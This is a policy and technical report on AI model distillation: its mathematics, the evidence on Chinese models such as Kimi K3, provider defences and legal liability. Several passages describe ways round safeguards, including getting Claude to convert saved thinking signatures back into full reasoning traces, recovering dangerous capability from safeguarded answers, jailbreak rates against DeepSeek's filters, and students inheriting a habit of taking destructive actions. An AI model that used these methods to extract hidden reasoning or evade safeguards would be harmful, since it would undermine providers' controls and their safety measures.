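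Developers may also be able to publish a useful model that never learned the most dangerous material. Removing certain biological texts before pre-training leaves less knowledge for a malicious user to recover, though users could still supply the missing information themselves, and a capable model might work some of it out. Harmful hacking skills are harder to separate from useful ones, because finding a flaw to repair takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit. Casper and colleagues consider this an open question.

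US policy has changed considerably since the government first studied open weights. A 2023 executive order required the Commerce Department to report on their benefits and risks. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, published the report in 2024, before DeepSeek R1 and the later Chinese releases. The government has since begun to promote American open-weight models through the Energy Department's Genesis Open Models Initiative, and has intervened directly in the release of closed models.

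In June, Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 and Mythos 5 because the Commerce Department required a licence to give any foreign person access and the company could not check every user's nationality (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). OpenAI then limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess its abilities, and opened it to the public on 9 July (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*). Both interventions worked because the companies still controlled access to their models. Moonshot no longer controls access to the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded, and no one can restore that control.

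## How distillation works and what it can transfer

A company that keeps its model's weights secret still sends the model's answers to customers, and a competitor can train its own model on those answers. How much the competitor gains depends on what the answers contain and how good its own model already is.

### Learning from probabilities

Distillation started as a way to shrink a developer's own models. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained small networks to imitate large ones. The small networks achieved most of the large networks' accuracy and took much less compute to run.

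A network that classifies pictures gives every possible answer a score. The softmax formula turns these scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of answer i. T is the temperature, which is normally 1, and a higher temperature makes the probabilities more even. Hinton and colleagues gave the example of a photograph of a BMW, which a network is unlikely to mistake for a garbage truck but even less likely to mistake for a carrot. With invented scores, the teacher's probabilities might look like this:

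| Answer | Score | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | 4 | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Garbage truck | 2 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Carrot | 0 | 0.02 | 0.09 |

At T = 1, the exponentials of the scores are about 54.6, 7.4 and 1, and dividing each by their sum gives the probabilities. At T = 2, the formula halves the scores before taking the exponentials.

The ordinary training label for a picture of a BMW is just "BMW". The teacher's probabilities also show that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than like a carrot, and a student that learns many such similarities classifies new pictures better. At a temperature of 1, the wrong answers have such low probabilities that they barely affect the student's training. A higher temperature gives them more influence.

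The student calculates its own probabilities at the same temperature, and training adjusts its weights to reduce this loss:

loss = T² · KL(teacher ‖ student) = T² · Σᵢ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The teacher's probabilities are p and the student's are q. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets match and grows as they move apart. Softening the probabilities also shrinks the adjustments to the student, roughly in proportion to 1/T², and the factor T² restores their size. After training, the student runs at the normal temperature of 1.

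Suppose a student also gives "BMW" a probability of 0.87 but divides the rest equally between the garbage truck and the carrot. Training on an ordinary label would not penalise the student for rating those two equally likely. The distillation loss is about 0.04 at T = 1 and 0.15 at T = 2, so the higher temperature penalises this error more.

Hinton and colleagues tested distillation on handwritten digits. A large network made 67 errors on the test and a small one made 146. When they trained the small network to also match the large one's softened probabilities, it made only 74. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. It at first chose 3 too rarely, but after one correction for this it recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the small probabilities of "3" that the large network gave to images of other digits.

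### Learning from text

A language model makes the same calculation for every token it writes, choosing from a vocabulary of many thousands. Its customers usually see only the tokens it chose. Providers used to offer the probabilities more widely, but many have restricted them because they make copying easier, according to Libon, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?*

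A developer that distils a closed model therefore usually has to train the student on the teacher's text, with a different loss:

loss = −Σ log q(next token)

For each token of the teacher's answer, q is the probability that the student would have given it after reading the request and the answer so far. If those probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8 for a three-token answer, the loss is 0.69 + 1.39 + 0.22 = 2.30. Training reduces the loss by making those tokens more probable. This is ordinary fine-tuning, except that another model wrote the examples.

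One written answer carries much less information than a full set of probabilities. In the BMW example, the teacher would most likely write "BMW", and the student would learn nothing about trucks or carrots. If the teacher answered the same question a hundred times, about twelve answers would be "garbage truck" and one or two would be "carrot". Repeated requests can therefore recover the approximate probabilities, but this costs much more.

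Some of a teacher model's properties barely transfer to a student trained on its text. In *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*, Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) trained some teachers on questions from two science benchmarks, GPQA and ARC-Challenge, and others to refuse any request that contained certain trigger words. They then trained four small students on the teachers' responses to ordinary instructions, using either the text of the responses or the teachers' probabilities. The table gives the students' average results.

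| Measure | Before distillation | After training on text | After training on probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA score | 26.3% | 31.1% | 31.1% |
| ARC-Challenge score | 72.7% | 75.9% | 75.2% |
| Refusals when the trigger appears | 0.8% | 1.1% | 57.5% |

Benchmark training probably changes a teacher's responses slightly on many subjects, so its effects are spread throughout the student's training data. The triggered refusal leaves ordinary text almost unchanged. But the trigger consisted of common words, and each probably made a refusal slightly more likely even in a harmless request. That increase would appear in the teacher's output probabilities but not in its text.

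Students' benchmark scores rose even when the teachers' text contained only sequences of numbers. The smallest student's ARC-Challenge score rose from 50.0% to 56.3% with a teacher that had benchmark training, but fell to 47.4% with one that had none. On GPQA, the difference between the two was only 1.5 percentage points in favor of the teacher with benchmark training, or three questions, which could easily be chance.

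This route probably wouldn't help a company much in distilling a rival's model. Every student in the experiment came from the same model family as its teacher, and Mansurov and colleagues cite earlier work in which traits passed through numbers only when the models shared a base. But the experiment does show that a student can score better on a benchmark because its teacher trained on the questions, even if the student did not.

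### Reasoning traces, tasks and grades

Developers can also use a teacher to write reasoning traces. If the answer to a mathematics problem is 42, the answer gives the student only a token or two to imitate. A trace may contain thousands of tokens, covering the choice of method, the checks and the corrected mistakes. The equivalent for an AI agent is a trajectory, a record of the commands it ran and the results. Academic researchers collect trajectories from closed models too. *SWE-Next* (2026) used 3,700 trajectories from Claude 4.5 Sonnet and GPT-5-mini to train coding models with 7 and 14 billion parameters.

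A teacher can also write tasks for the student to practise on. In reinforcement learning, a student improves by trial and error, which requires many problems with checkable answers. The teacher might write a programming exercise, a sample solution and a set of tests that every correct program must pass. The student then attempts the exercise and doesn't need to copy the teacher's solution. Anthropic says some distillers want tens of thousands of such tasks.

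The third use is grading. During reinforcement learning, the student attempts each task several times, and training makes its better attempts more likely. The method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) compares each attempt with the others at the same task:

advantage = (grade − average grade) / standard deviation of the grades

If four attempts receive grades of 1, 0, 0 and 1, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5. The successful attempts then have an advantage of +1 and the failures have −1, so training makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely.

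A simple program can grade mathematics or code, but essays and data analysis need a judge. A strong closed model can serve as the judge by grading against a list of criteria. The student then learns from its own attempts, so it could become better at the task than the judge, provided the judge can recognise a better answer. But the student may also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes, which is why DeepSeek avoided model judges for R1's reasoning tasks.

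Grading and task-writing are quite different from the method of 2015, though accusers count them as distillation too.

### How much ability transfers

Early experiments suggested that students copied a teacher's style much better than its abilities. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly from conversations with ChatGPT. Human raters judged about 70% of the best student's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But the students had learned to sound confident and lay out their answers as ChatGPT did, and raters without specialist knowledge often missed the errors.

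On a test of factual questions, the 13-billion-parameter model scored 20 before this training and 15 after it, compared with ChatGPT's 31. When Gudibande and colleagues instead trained the same model on about 6,000 questions and answers that resembled the test, its score rose to 27. Starting with a larger model helped more than adding ChatGPT data. They concluded that a model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training, and that fine-tuning mainly teaches it to use that knowledge.

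These results are a poor guide to what a large developer can do now. The student models were small, the data contained no long reasoning traces, and Gudibande and colleagues acknowledged that better ways of collecting data might work.

DeepSeek got far better results from distillation two years later. It trained Qwen2.5-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba with 32 billion parameters, on about 800,000 samples generated with R1. For comparison, it trained the same base model separately for more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning without a teacher.

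| Test | Reinforcement learning alone | Distilled from R1 | R1 itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 47.0% | 72.6% | 79.8% |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 91.6% | 94.3% | 97.3% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 55.0% | 62.1% | 71.5% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 40.2% | 57.2% | 65.9% |

On every test, the distilled student scored within about ten points of its teacher, a model some twenty times its size. The comparison favours distillation in one respect, because DeepSeek had R1's complete reasoning traces, whereas the main American developers now hide those of their own models. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is cheap and effective, but that going beyond human intelligence may still take stronger base models and larger-scale reinforcement learning.

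A developer can use both distillation and reinforcement learning, and the combination seems to work best. In *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning*, Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) compared the methods by training models on the same mathematics questions. Unlike DeepSeek, they found that reinforcement learning usually beat distillation. Their main teacher model had only 14 billion parameters, which may have limited what distillation could transfer. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning beat either method alone, though they could test this only on models of up to 3 billion parameters.

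Distillation complements reinforcement learning, which needs some successes to start from. If every attempt at a task fails, all the grades are equal and the student learns nothing from it. DeepSeek drew 16 attempts per question, so a student that solves a problem once in a thousand tries would have only a 1.6% chance of succeeding at least once. If distillation raises its success rate to 5%, that chance becomes 56%. Reinforcement learning can then make the successful approach reliable. Consistent with this, Javaheri and colleagues found that distillation mainly increased the range of problems a student could solve in many attempts, while reinforcement learning did more to improve its accuracy on the first attempt.

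The strongest available model isn't always the best teacher. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) describes a "Gap Curse", in which a small student learns less well when the teacher's reasoning is too complex for it to imitate. Shorter reasoning can also be harder to learn from. In *Distilled Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-training* (2026), two teachers were almost equally accurate, but one had learned to reason more briefly. The student trained from that teacher scored 56.9%, while the other student scored 59.0%.

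The choice of examples can matter more than the choice of teacher model. *From Patches to Trajectories* (2026) improved how training data for coding agents is constructed, and the gains differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points between a stronger and a weaker teacher.

*Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) also found that quality mattered. A model that scored 47.9% on a benchmark of command-line work reached 48.3% after training on 250 successful trajectories, and 50.6% with 838 trajectories and the same total amount of training. Training on failed trajectories reduced the score to 46.8%. A developer with millions of exchanges may therefore gain much less than expected if it cannot tell the good ones from the bad.

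*HEAL* (2026) points out that discarding the teacher's failures also removes most of the hardest problems from the data. Even so, the trained model in the command-line experiment improved on some kinds of scientific software for which the teacher had never produced a successful trajectory. Its success rate rose from 4.8% to 14.3% in one field and from 16.7% to 33.3% in another, though these percentages probably represent only a few tasks. It solved no tasks in three other fields.

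Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than the campaigns it described had collected. It published no figures, but DeepSeek's results with 800,000 samples make the claim plausible. None of these experiments shows that distillation can replace pre-training, because every student model was capable before distillation began.

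### Dangerous abilities without the safeguards

A developer cannot stop an ability from transferring just by keeping a subject out of the teacher model's answers. The student model that recognised 3s without having seen one is a small-scale example. Planning a long task, finding an error in a calculation or working out why an experiment failed takes much the same skill in harmless work as in dangerous work. This would explain Anthropic's September finding that dangerous abilities can transfer from exchanges mostly about other subjects.

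The best published evidence is *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, 2026). It reports that training an open-weight model on a safeguarded model's harmless answers closed about 40% of the capability gap between it and an unrestricted frontier model in one dangerous field. Answers from less closely related subjects closed much less of the gap. This supports Anthropic's claim for neighbouring subjects, but gives less reason to think that, say, ordinary coding exchanges would teach a model much biology.

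Safeguards transfer less readily, partly because some are not in the teacher's weights. DeepSeek's online service, for example, checked conversations with R1 against a list of keywords and sent suspicious ones to a second model for review. In the company's own tests, 25.2% of R1's answers to sensitive questions were unsafe without this system and 8.5% with it. When the testers added jailbreaks, the figures were 85.9% without it and 4.3% with it.

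A model's refusals come from its weights, but a student learns them from text only if the text contains them. A training set of a million answers about programming may contain no refusals to help with a weapon, and the developer can delete any that do appear. Similarly, the triggered refusals in Mansurov and colleagues' experiment hardly passed through text. The parallel is inexact because those teachers refused in response to arbitrary words, while an ordinary model refuses many kinds of harmful request.

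Some student models become safer through distillation. Gudibande and colleagues found that theirs wrote less toxic text than the base models and learned to decline questionable requests, because the training data contained ChatGPT's cautious responses. But deliberate attempts to transfer safety can backfire. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) reports that training open models on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini made them less safe.

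Unsafe habits can also pass to a student without being visible in its training data. In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026), students became more likely to take destructive actions when their instructions were ambiguous, though they still mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions. The experiment covered four habits and two model families. Evidence on the subject is thin because, as *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes, studies of distillation usually test whether a student has kept the teacher's abilities, not its safety.

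A distilled model can still be safe if its developer adds safety training. For R1's safety training, DeepSeek used 106,000 prompts with responses labelled safe or unsafe. Anthropic's warning applies most strongly to developers that copy a model's abilities without adding any safety training.

### What providers can do, and what it costs their customers

Providers can hinder distillation by revealing less information with their answers, making the answers less useful for training, or blocking distillers' access. Withholding token probabilities removes the richest source of information, but it also removes a convenient measure of the model's confidence for honest customers.

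OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also replace reasoning traces with summaries. This makes it harder for customers to find out where a calculation went wrong, and it may do less to prevent distillation than providers hope. Javaheri and colleagues tested models from all three companies and found that the information still visible to customers was about as useful for training a student model as full traces, once the student had gone through reinforcement learning. Their student was small, so the result may not hold for a frontier model. The anonymous account of Z.ai's delayed GLM-5.5 suggests that better safeguards do make distillation somewhat harder in practice.

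A provider can also alter the answers themselves. "Antidistillation sampling" changes which tokens the teacher chooses, favouring those predicted to make a student worse. Libon and colleagues report that this cuts a student's accuracy by about 40% but also lowers the teacher's by 20%. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much, and found that reinforcement learning almost completely restored the students' performance unless the alteration was severe enough to ruin the teacher's.

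Rewriting a model's output after it is generated may do less damage to the answers. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) proposes using a second model to rewrite each reasoning trace so that it is less useful for training other models or carries a watermark. Some providers already use related methods. According to Libon and colleagues, leaked source code for Anthropic's Claude Code showed that the service silently added descriptions of invented tools to some sessions, presumably to make them less useful as training data.

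Libon and colleagues argue that the effect of each of these defences depends on how many requests a distiller can make, how many good prompts it has and which features the service offers. Most published evaluations assume that the distiller asks each question once and trains on the answers as they are. When Libon and colleagues changed such assumptions, a defence that had looked effective no longer did.

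A more basic problem with altering answers is that it also harms legitimate users. Javaheri and colleagues give the example of a mathematical proof, which a researcher may need for a paper and a distiller may want as training data. Leaving out steps makes the proof worse for both, and the provider cannot tell from a single request which of them is asking.

The difference shows only over many requests, so Javaheri and colleagues suggest that providers look for defences that work on batches of requests. Anthropic already looks for coordinated accounts and tries to trace them to one organisation, so it can act against them together instead of banning them one by one. It also has classifiers that recognise attempts to extract reasoning.

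Detection has a large advantage over altering the model's answers because it leaves them intact for everyone else. But a wrongly suspected customer may lose access in the middle of a project, and a legitimate company that sends many similar requests is more likely to be suspected. The provider also has to monitor how customers use the model, which some will dislike. Distillers can respond by spreading their requests more thinly, and detection can't prevent the use of exchanges that a reseller has already saved and sold.

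## How far distillation explains the Chinese models

Distillation can greatly improve a student model that is already capable, but experiments on other models don't show how much it improved any particular Chinese one. American officials tend to combine three claims: that Chinese companies queried American models on a large scale, that they trained on the answers, and that this training accounts for their models' abilities. There is good public evidence of the querying, weaker evidence of the training, and little evidence of how much the training contributed to the models' abilities.

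### From queries to abilities

Anthropic traced requests to several companies through account records, and OpenAI and Google have described campaigns against their own models. Outsiders can't check those records, but the accused companies haven't rebutted the details. Developers also query rival models for reasons other than distillation, such as writing code or comparing results. Moonshot's launch post for Kimi K3 gives Claude Fable 5's score on Moonshot's internal coding benchmark, so someone must have run Fable on it before the launch. Requests from Moonshot to Fable therefore wouldn't by themselves show that Moonshot trained on the answers.

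A provider can't see what a customer does with its model's answers, so evidence that the customer trained on them is usually indirect. SenseTime is an exception. Anthropic says the company used Claude to launch and monitor its training runs, which let Anthropic see the training itself.

The best evidence that Moonshot trained on Claude's output is the trouble it took to get reasoning traces. Anthropic sends customers a "thinking signature" in place of Claude's full reasoning and uses it to look up the reasoning later in the conversation. According to Anthropic, Moonshot saved these signatures, started new sessions and got Claude to convert them back into full traces. Moonshot would have had no use for the traces if it only wanted to pass off Claude's answers as Kimi's.

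This still doesn't show that the traces went into K3. Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, notes in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026) that a teacher's outputs sometimes unexpectedly make the student worse. Developers have to experiment to find which data help, and may discard much of what they collect.

The NSA, CISA and FBI infer from the scale and sophistication of the distillation campaigns that distillation is the "critical core" of Chinese AI development. But the companies' effort shows only that they expected distillation to help, not how much it helped.

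### Whether Moonshot had time to distil Fable

The White House accused Moonshot of copying Fable, and Moonshot's defenders replied that it had not had time to do so. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, who wrote that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that the company had trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS".

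Both dates are wrong. Fable 5 became generally available on 9 June (AWS, 2026). Anthropic suspended it on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). K3 launched on 16 July, the date SemiAnalysis found on both Moonshot's blog index and its announcement on X. The launches were 37 days apart, but Fable was available for only about 18 of those days.

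A developer can train a model on a rival's answers during post-training, after pre-training is complete. Moonshot therefore would not have had to train K3 from scratch after Fable appeared, contrary to another assumption in Xian's joke.

Lambert makes a better argument, about timing, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*. A rival's answers are most useful in fine-tuning near the start of post-training, after which the developer still has to generate and filter more data and do extensive reinforcement learning. Lambert therefore concludes that Fable probably had no impact on K3 or GLM-5.2.

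Moonshot's published account of K3 supports this. ArXivIQ's *Kimi K3: Open Frontier Intelligence* (2026), a summary of the technical report, describes fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning in three areas (general tasks, agentic tasks and coding), each at three levels of reasoning effort. According to research notes by Oratis (2026), this produced nine specialist models, which Moonshot then distilled into one. Moonshot would have had to take answers collected from Fable on 9 June through all these steps in about five weeks, and answers collected in July in about two. Moonshot also says that late in development an early version of K3 was doing most of the team's optimisation of low-level chip software.

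Some uses of Fable would have taken less time, such as grading K3's answers or a short final round of fine-tuning on particular weaknesses. Cost wouldn't have prevented this, since a million answers of 10,000 tokens each would have cost about $500,000 at Fable's launch price of $50 per million output tokens. The dates make it very unlikely that Fable was the main source of K3's abilities, but they don't rule out some Fable data in K3.

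Fable's safeguards were another obstacle. Anthropic said at Fable's launch that Claude Opus 4.8 would answer any request that the classifiers flagged as distillation, so a campaign aimed at Fable could have ended up collecting many answers from Opus. The only distillation case that Anthropic linked to Fable was Zhipu's abandoned attempt. Anthropic says Moonshot targeted Opus, which also fits the dates much better because Moonshot could have used earlier Opus models throughout K3's post-training.

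### How much data 23 million exchanges contain

Anthropic counted over 23 million exchanges from Moonshot between May and July but didn't give their length. At 2,000 to 10,000 tokens each, they would contain 46 to 230 billion tokens. In February, Lambert assumed 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange for an earlier set of campaigns, so the table also includes a total at 25,000. It compares the totals with the 15.5 trillion tokens that Moonshot used to pre-train Kimi K2, according to *Kimi K2* (2025), and the roughly 20 billion tokens used to fine-tune Olmo 3.

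| Tokens per exchange | Total tokens | Compared with K2's pre-training data | Compared with Olmo 3's fine-tuning data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 46 billion | 0.3% | 2.3 times |
| 10,000 | 230 billion | 1.5% | 11.5 times |
| 25,000 | 575 billion | 3.7% | 29 times |

K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as K2 and probably needed at least as much pre-training data, so the exchanges would have made up at most a few per cent of that data. Since a model gets most of its knowledge in pre-training, Moonshot can't have obtained most of K3's knowledge from the exchanges.

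Post-training needs far less data than pretraining because it mainly teaches the model to use what it already knows. Many examples can also reinforce the same habit, as when thousands of trajectories show Claude reading an error message, changing the program and running it again. Lambert says fine-tuning sets have typically contained about a million prompts. DeepSeek's 800,000 samples from R1 were enough to greatly improve a much smaller model. There were nearly 29 times as many Moonshot exchanges, but they wouldn't have had 29 times the effect, because K3 was probably much closer to its teacher's level and had less to learn.

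The amount Moonshot could have used for K3 is uncertain. If it sent requests at a steady rate, it had made about 8 million exchanges by the end of May and 19 million by K3's launch, and the rest came too late to use. Coding agents often resend the whole conversation with each request, so the totals may count the same text many times. But they leave out campaigns Anthropic didn't detect, exchanges bought from resellers, answers from other American models, and the 3.4 million exchanges Anthropic reported in February.

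Claude's answers could have been a noticeable part of even the pre-training data for Alibaba's Qwen models. At 2,000 to 10,000 tokens each, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges with Claude would contain about 300 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens. The higher figure is nearly a tenth of K2's pre-training data.

### Tests of a model's origin

Outsiders can't inspect Moonshot's training data, but they can examine K3's output for signs of Claude. The simplest test is to ask the model what it is. In *Does distilling Claude carry the persona with it*, K3 ran without a system prompt and called itself Kimi in six of ten runs and Claude in the other four. Lambert's explanation is that a model trained to predict Claude's text token by token also learns the phrases that often appear in it, including Claude's name.

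With only ten runs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 17% to 69%. The result also depends on how the tester phrases the question. A parallel study by Greenblatt, described in the same article, found that most of the Claude claims came from a single phrasing.

Models also misname themselves for reasons other than distillation. *Who do LLMs self identify as* reports that about 60% of 190 models gave a wrong name at least once, although the median model did so in under 1% of its answers. According to *Some models don't identify with their official name*, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 called itself ChatGPT in response to one Chinese prompt and DeepSeek in response to another. Hardly anyone would take that as proof that Anthropic distilled DeepSeek. The web contains many chatbot conversations, and a model can learn a rival's name from them.

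K3's rate is much higher than the median, so K3 probably trained on a good deal of Claude's text. But the rate doesn't show whether any of that text came from Fable, because Kimi K2.5, released months before Fable, already introduced itself as Claude when a user wrote "hi". If the testers reached K3 through Moonshot's online service, and Moonshot forwarded some requests to Claude, as Anthropic alleges, the answer "Claude" could sometimes have been correct.

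A model that identifies itself correctly may still have been trained on Claude's answers. In Greenblatt's study, a Qwen model never claimed to be Claude in 48 samples, although Anthropic accuses Alibaba, which develops Qwen, of the largest distillation campaign. A developer can remove a rival's name from its training data with a simple text search, or get the rival's model to use a different name. The NSA, CISA and FBI say that MiniMax inserted instructions meant to make Claude Code identify itself as a MiniMax product.

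Another test measures statistical similarity. An analyst trains a classifier to tell which of several known models wrote an answer, then applies it to the suspected student's answers. But two models can write alike because they trained on the same web pages or learned from the same third model. Reinforcement learning can also change a student's style enough to hide its teacher. Suppose the test flags 90% of models that trained on Claude's answers and 30% of those that didn't. If half of all the suspected models trained on Claude's answers, there is still a one in four chance that a flagged model didn't. Similarity is also a poor measure of what the student gained, since the student models that Gudibande and colleagues trained copied ChatGPT's style much better than its knowledge.

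A watermark could give much stronger evidence. In one common design, the provider uses a secret key to select half the vocabulary before each token, and the model chooses from that half slightly more often than it otherwise would. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can count the favoured tokens. A student trained on enough of this text can pick up a faint version of the same preference. The test calculates:

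z = (G − N/2) / (√N / 2)

Here N is the number of tokens in the sample and G is the number of favoured ones. A student with no trace of the watermark should score near 0. If a student chooses favoured tokens 51% of the time, a sample of 1,000 tokens gives a score of only about 0.6, which could easily be chance. With 40,000 tokens the score rises to 4, which would occur by chance about once in 30,000 tests. Testers can easily generate that much text from an open-weight model.

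Even a clear watermark shows only that marked text was in the training data. The developer might have found that text on public web pages or bought it from a data vendor. A missing watermark doesn't rule out distillation, because the provider may not have used one, and rewriting the answers or training the model further can weaken it.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent's claim to have found American watermarks on "many of the Chinese models" is weak evidence without more detail. He named no model, developer or method in the remarks reported by The Standard's *US watermarks found on Chinese AI models Bessent tells Fox Business*. According to MeriTalk, he said in the same interview that the administration would look into whether Chinese models were stolen or distilled, so its inquiry was evidently unfinished. A real watermark test would need a key from an American developer. Anthropic doesn't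 mention watermarks among the defences it described in September, though it might use them secretly.

### Moonshot's own research and its chips

Moonshot has also published technical advances that it could not have extracted from Claude's answers to ordinary requests, because those answers don't reveal how Anthropic built the model. For K2, it developed a training method called MuonClip, which prevented the sudden jumps in error that can ruin a pre-training run. *Kimi K2.5* (2026) introduced Agent Swarm, in which the model divides a complex task into parts and works on them in parallel.

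K3 uses Kimi Delta Attention in three of every four attention layers, the parts of the network that relate tokens to one another. Standard attention compares each new token with every earlier one, while Moonshot's version updates a memory of fixed size. In a 2025 experimental model, this cut memory use by up to 75% and made output up to six times faster for very long inputs, according to *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works*. Oratis found that Moonshot had released six sets of supporting software under permissive licences, so other engineers can examine much of this work.

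These advances help explain how Moonshot could afford to train and run such a large model. They explain less of K3's coding ability, which depends heavily on post-training data. Developers can also use a rival's model for research without training on its answers. Anthropic says Alibaba did this for its work on model architecture.

Distillation can't have replaced most of the computing power that K3 needed. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token. K3 uses about 104 billion parameters for each token, so if it trained on as much text as K2, pre-training took about 10²⁵ operations. At typical efficiency, that would take 3,000 Nvidia H100 chips about three months. Reinforcement learning needs additional computing power because the model has to generate its own attempts.

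But a shortage of chips is a good reason to distil. Lambert argues that a company with more money than chips can pay for a rival's answers instead of generating training data on its own hardware. Buying answers is also much easier than smuggling tens of thousands of chips. However, Moonshot reportedly expects its releases to slow sharply if it loses access to computing power abroad, which suggests that training on Claude's answers does not remove the need for chips.

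### Estimates of distillation's share

There is no good public estimate of what percentage of the Chinese models' capabilities comes from distillation. The security agencies give it the largest role. In February, Lambert thought it wasn't a crucial factor in Chinese labs' post-training, though it could help them catch up quickly in a field where they had little data of their own. Lambert now thinks it is becoming less important as reinforcement learning accounts for more of the final performance. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (Beren, 2026), by a researcher at the AI company Zyphra, likewise describes distilled data as mostly a starting point, with the large gains coming from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

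Lambert and Beren have both trained models this way, but both work for organisations that train on other models' outputs. Some of Lambert's reasoning is also out of date. In February, Lambert dismissed DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible, but Anthropic later counted over 12 million from DeepSeek in two weeks. Anthropic's September account also describes Chinese companies using Claude to grade answers, write tasks and produce data for reinforcement learning, so Claude's role went beyond providing a starting point.

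Distillation can also matter more than its direct effect suggests, because it can supply the early successes that reinforcement learning builds on. Suppose a model scores 20 before post-training, 35 after distillation alone, 40 after reinforcement learning alone and 65 after both. Distillation adds 15 points when it comes first, but leaving it out of the full recipe lowers the final score by 25. Its contribution to K3 is therefore better judged by how much weaker or later the model would have been without it.

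Distillation probably contributed substantially to K3's coding and tool use, which Moonshot's earlier campaign targeted, but only a little to its general knowledge. K3's scores are consistent with this but don't prove it. K3 beat Fable by 42 to 35 on SWE Marathon, a test of long programming tasks, which imitation alone wouldn't easily explain. But a model can overtake the one it was distilled from, and Lambert believes Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet once moved ahead of the larger Opus partly in this way. In physics, where Lambert thinks distillation could help most, K3 scored only 23.4% on the CritPt benchmark, compared with 32.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

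Chinese developers would probably have progressed more slowly without answers from American models. Beren suggests they could instead pay Chinese experts to write training data, which would be slower and more expensive. Fedasiuk also concludes that stopping distillation would "slow, not stop, Chinese progress", and attributes DeepSeek R1's efficiency mainly to a change in reinforcement learning.

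### Evidence that would settle the question

An independent body such as CAISI could check whether the querying took place by examining the American companies' account records. Investigators would need more to establish whether Moonshot trained on the answers: its training data, testimony from its staff, or a test of the downloaded weights by someone who holds the watermark key. Anthropic's Claude Code reportedly added descriptions of non-existent tools to some sessions, which could also provide evidence. If a Chinese model tried to use one of those tools, that would be hard to explain unless it had been trained on material from those sessions.

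The most direct way to test how distillation affected K3's ability would be to repeat its post-training without the answers from American models and compare the two versions. Only Moonshot has the data to do this, and it has little reason to publish a result that might support sanctions. Anthropic could more easily publish the details of its own distillation experiments, including which student models it used, how many exchanges it trained them on and how much they improved. Outsiders could then roughly estimate what 23 million exchanges might add.

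Future releases will provide evidence too, because American companies have strengthened their defences. OpenAI says it stopped the extraction of its reasoning in late July, and Anthropic made Claude's reasoning harder to extract with Fable 5.1. If Chinese models depended heavily on that reasoning, they should now fall further behind. So far the signs conflict. An anonymous source blamed the delay of Z.ai's GLM-5.5 partly on better safeguards, but Raschka estimates that Moonshot's lag at release fell from 95 days for Kimi K3 to 64 for K3.1 Pro. Moonshot could have trained K3.1 Pro partly on answers it had already saved, so later models will be a better test. However, new American limits on Chinese companies' use of computing power abroad could also slow those models, which will make the effect of the safeguards harder to isolate.

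## Whether unauthorised distillation breaks the law

Existing cases suggest that it is easier to hold a company liable for how it obtained a model's answers than for training on them. *License to Distill*, published by Variant, an investment firm with a stake in the outcome, reaches the same conclusion. A court could find that Moonshot broke the law without deciding how much Claude's answers improved Kimi K3, or that Moonshot trained on millions of those answers but only breached a contract. No American court appears to have ruled on either question.

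### Contract

A developer that sues for breach of contract has to show that the customer accepted its terms, broke them and caused it a loss. The first two are easy to show against a customer who signed up directly. Henderson and Lemley (2024) explain in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* that most American courts enforce online terms if the site gives users reasonable notice of them, and Anthropic requires people to accept its terms before opening a Claude account. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI all forbid customers to use their services to develop competing models.

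The strongest defence is preemption, meaning that federal copyright law overrides the ban on training in a company's terms of use. Contract claims arise under state law, and the Copyright Act displaces state-law rights that are equivalent to copyright. Preemption can apply even to text that nobody holds a copyright in. Congress left such text free for anyone to copy, and terms of use that gave a company the same control as a copyright could undo that choice.

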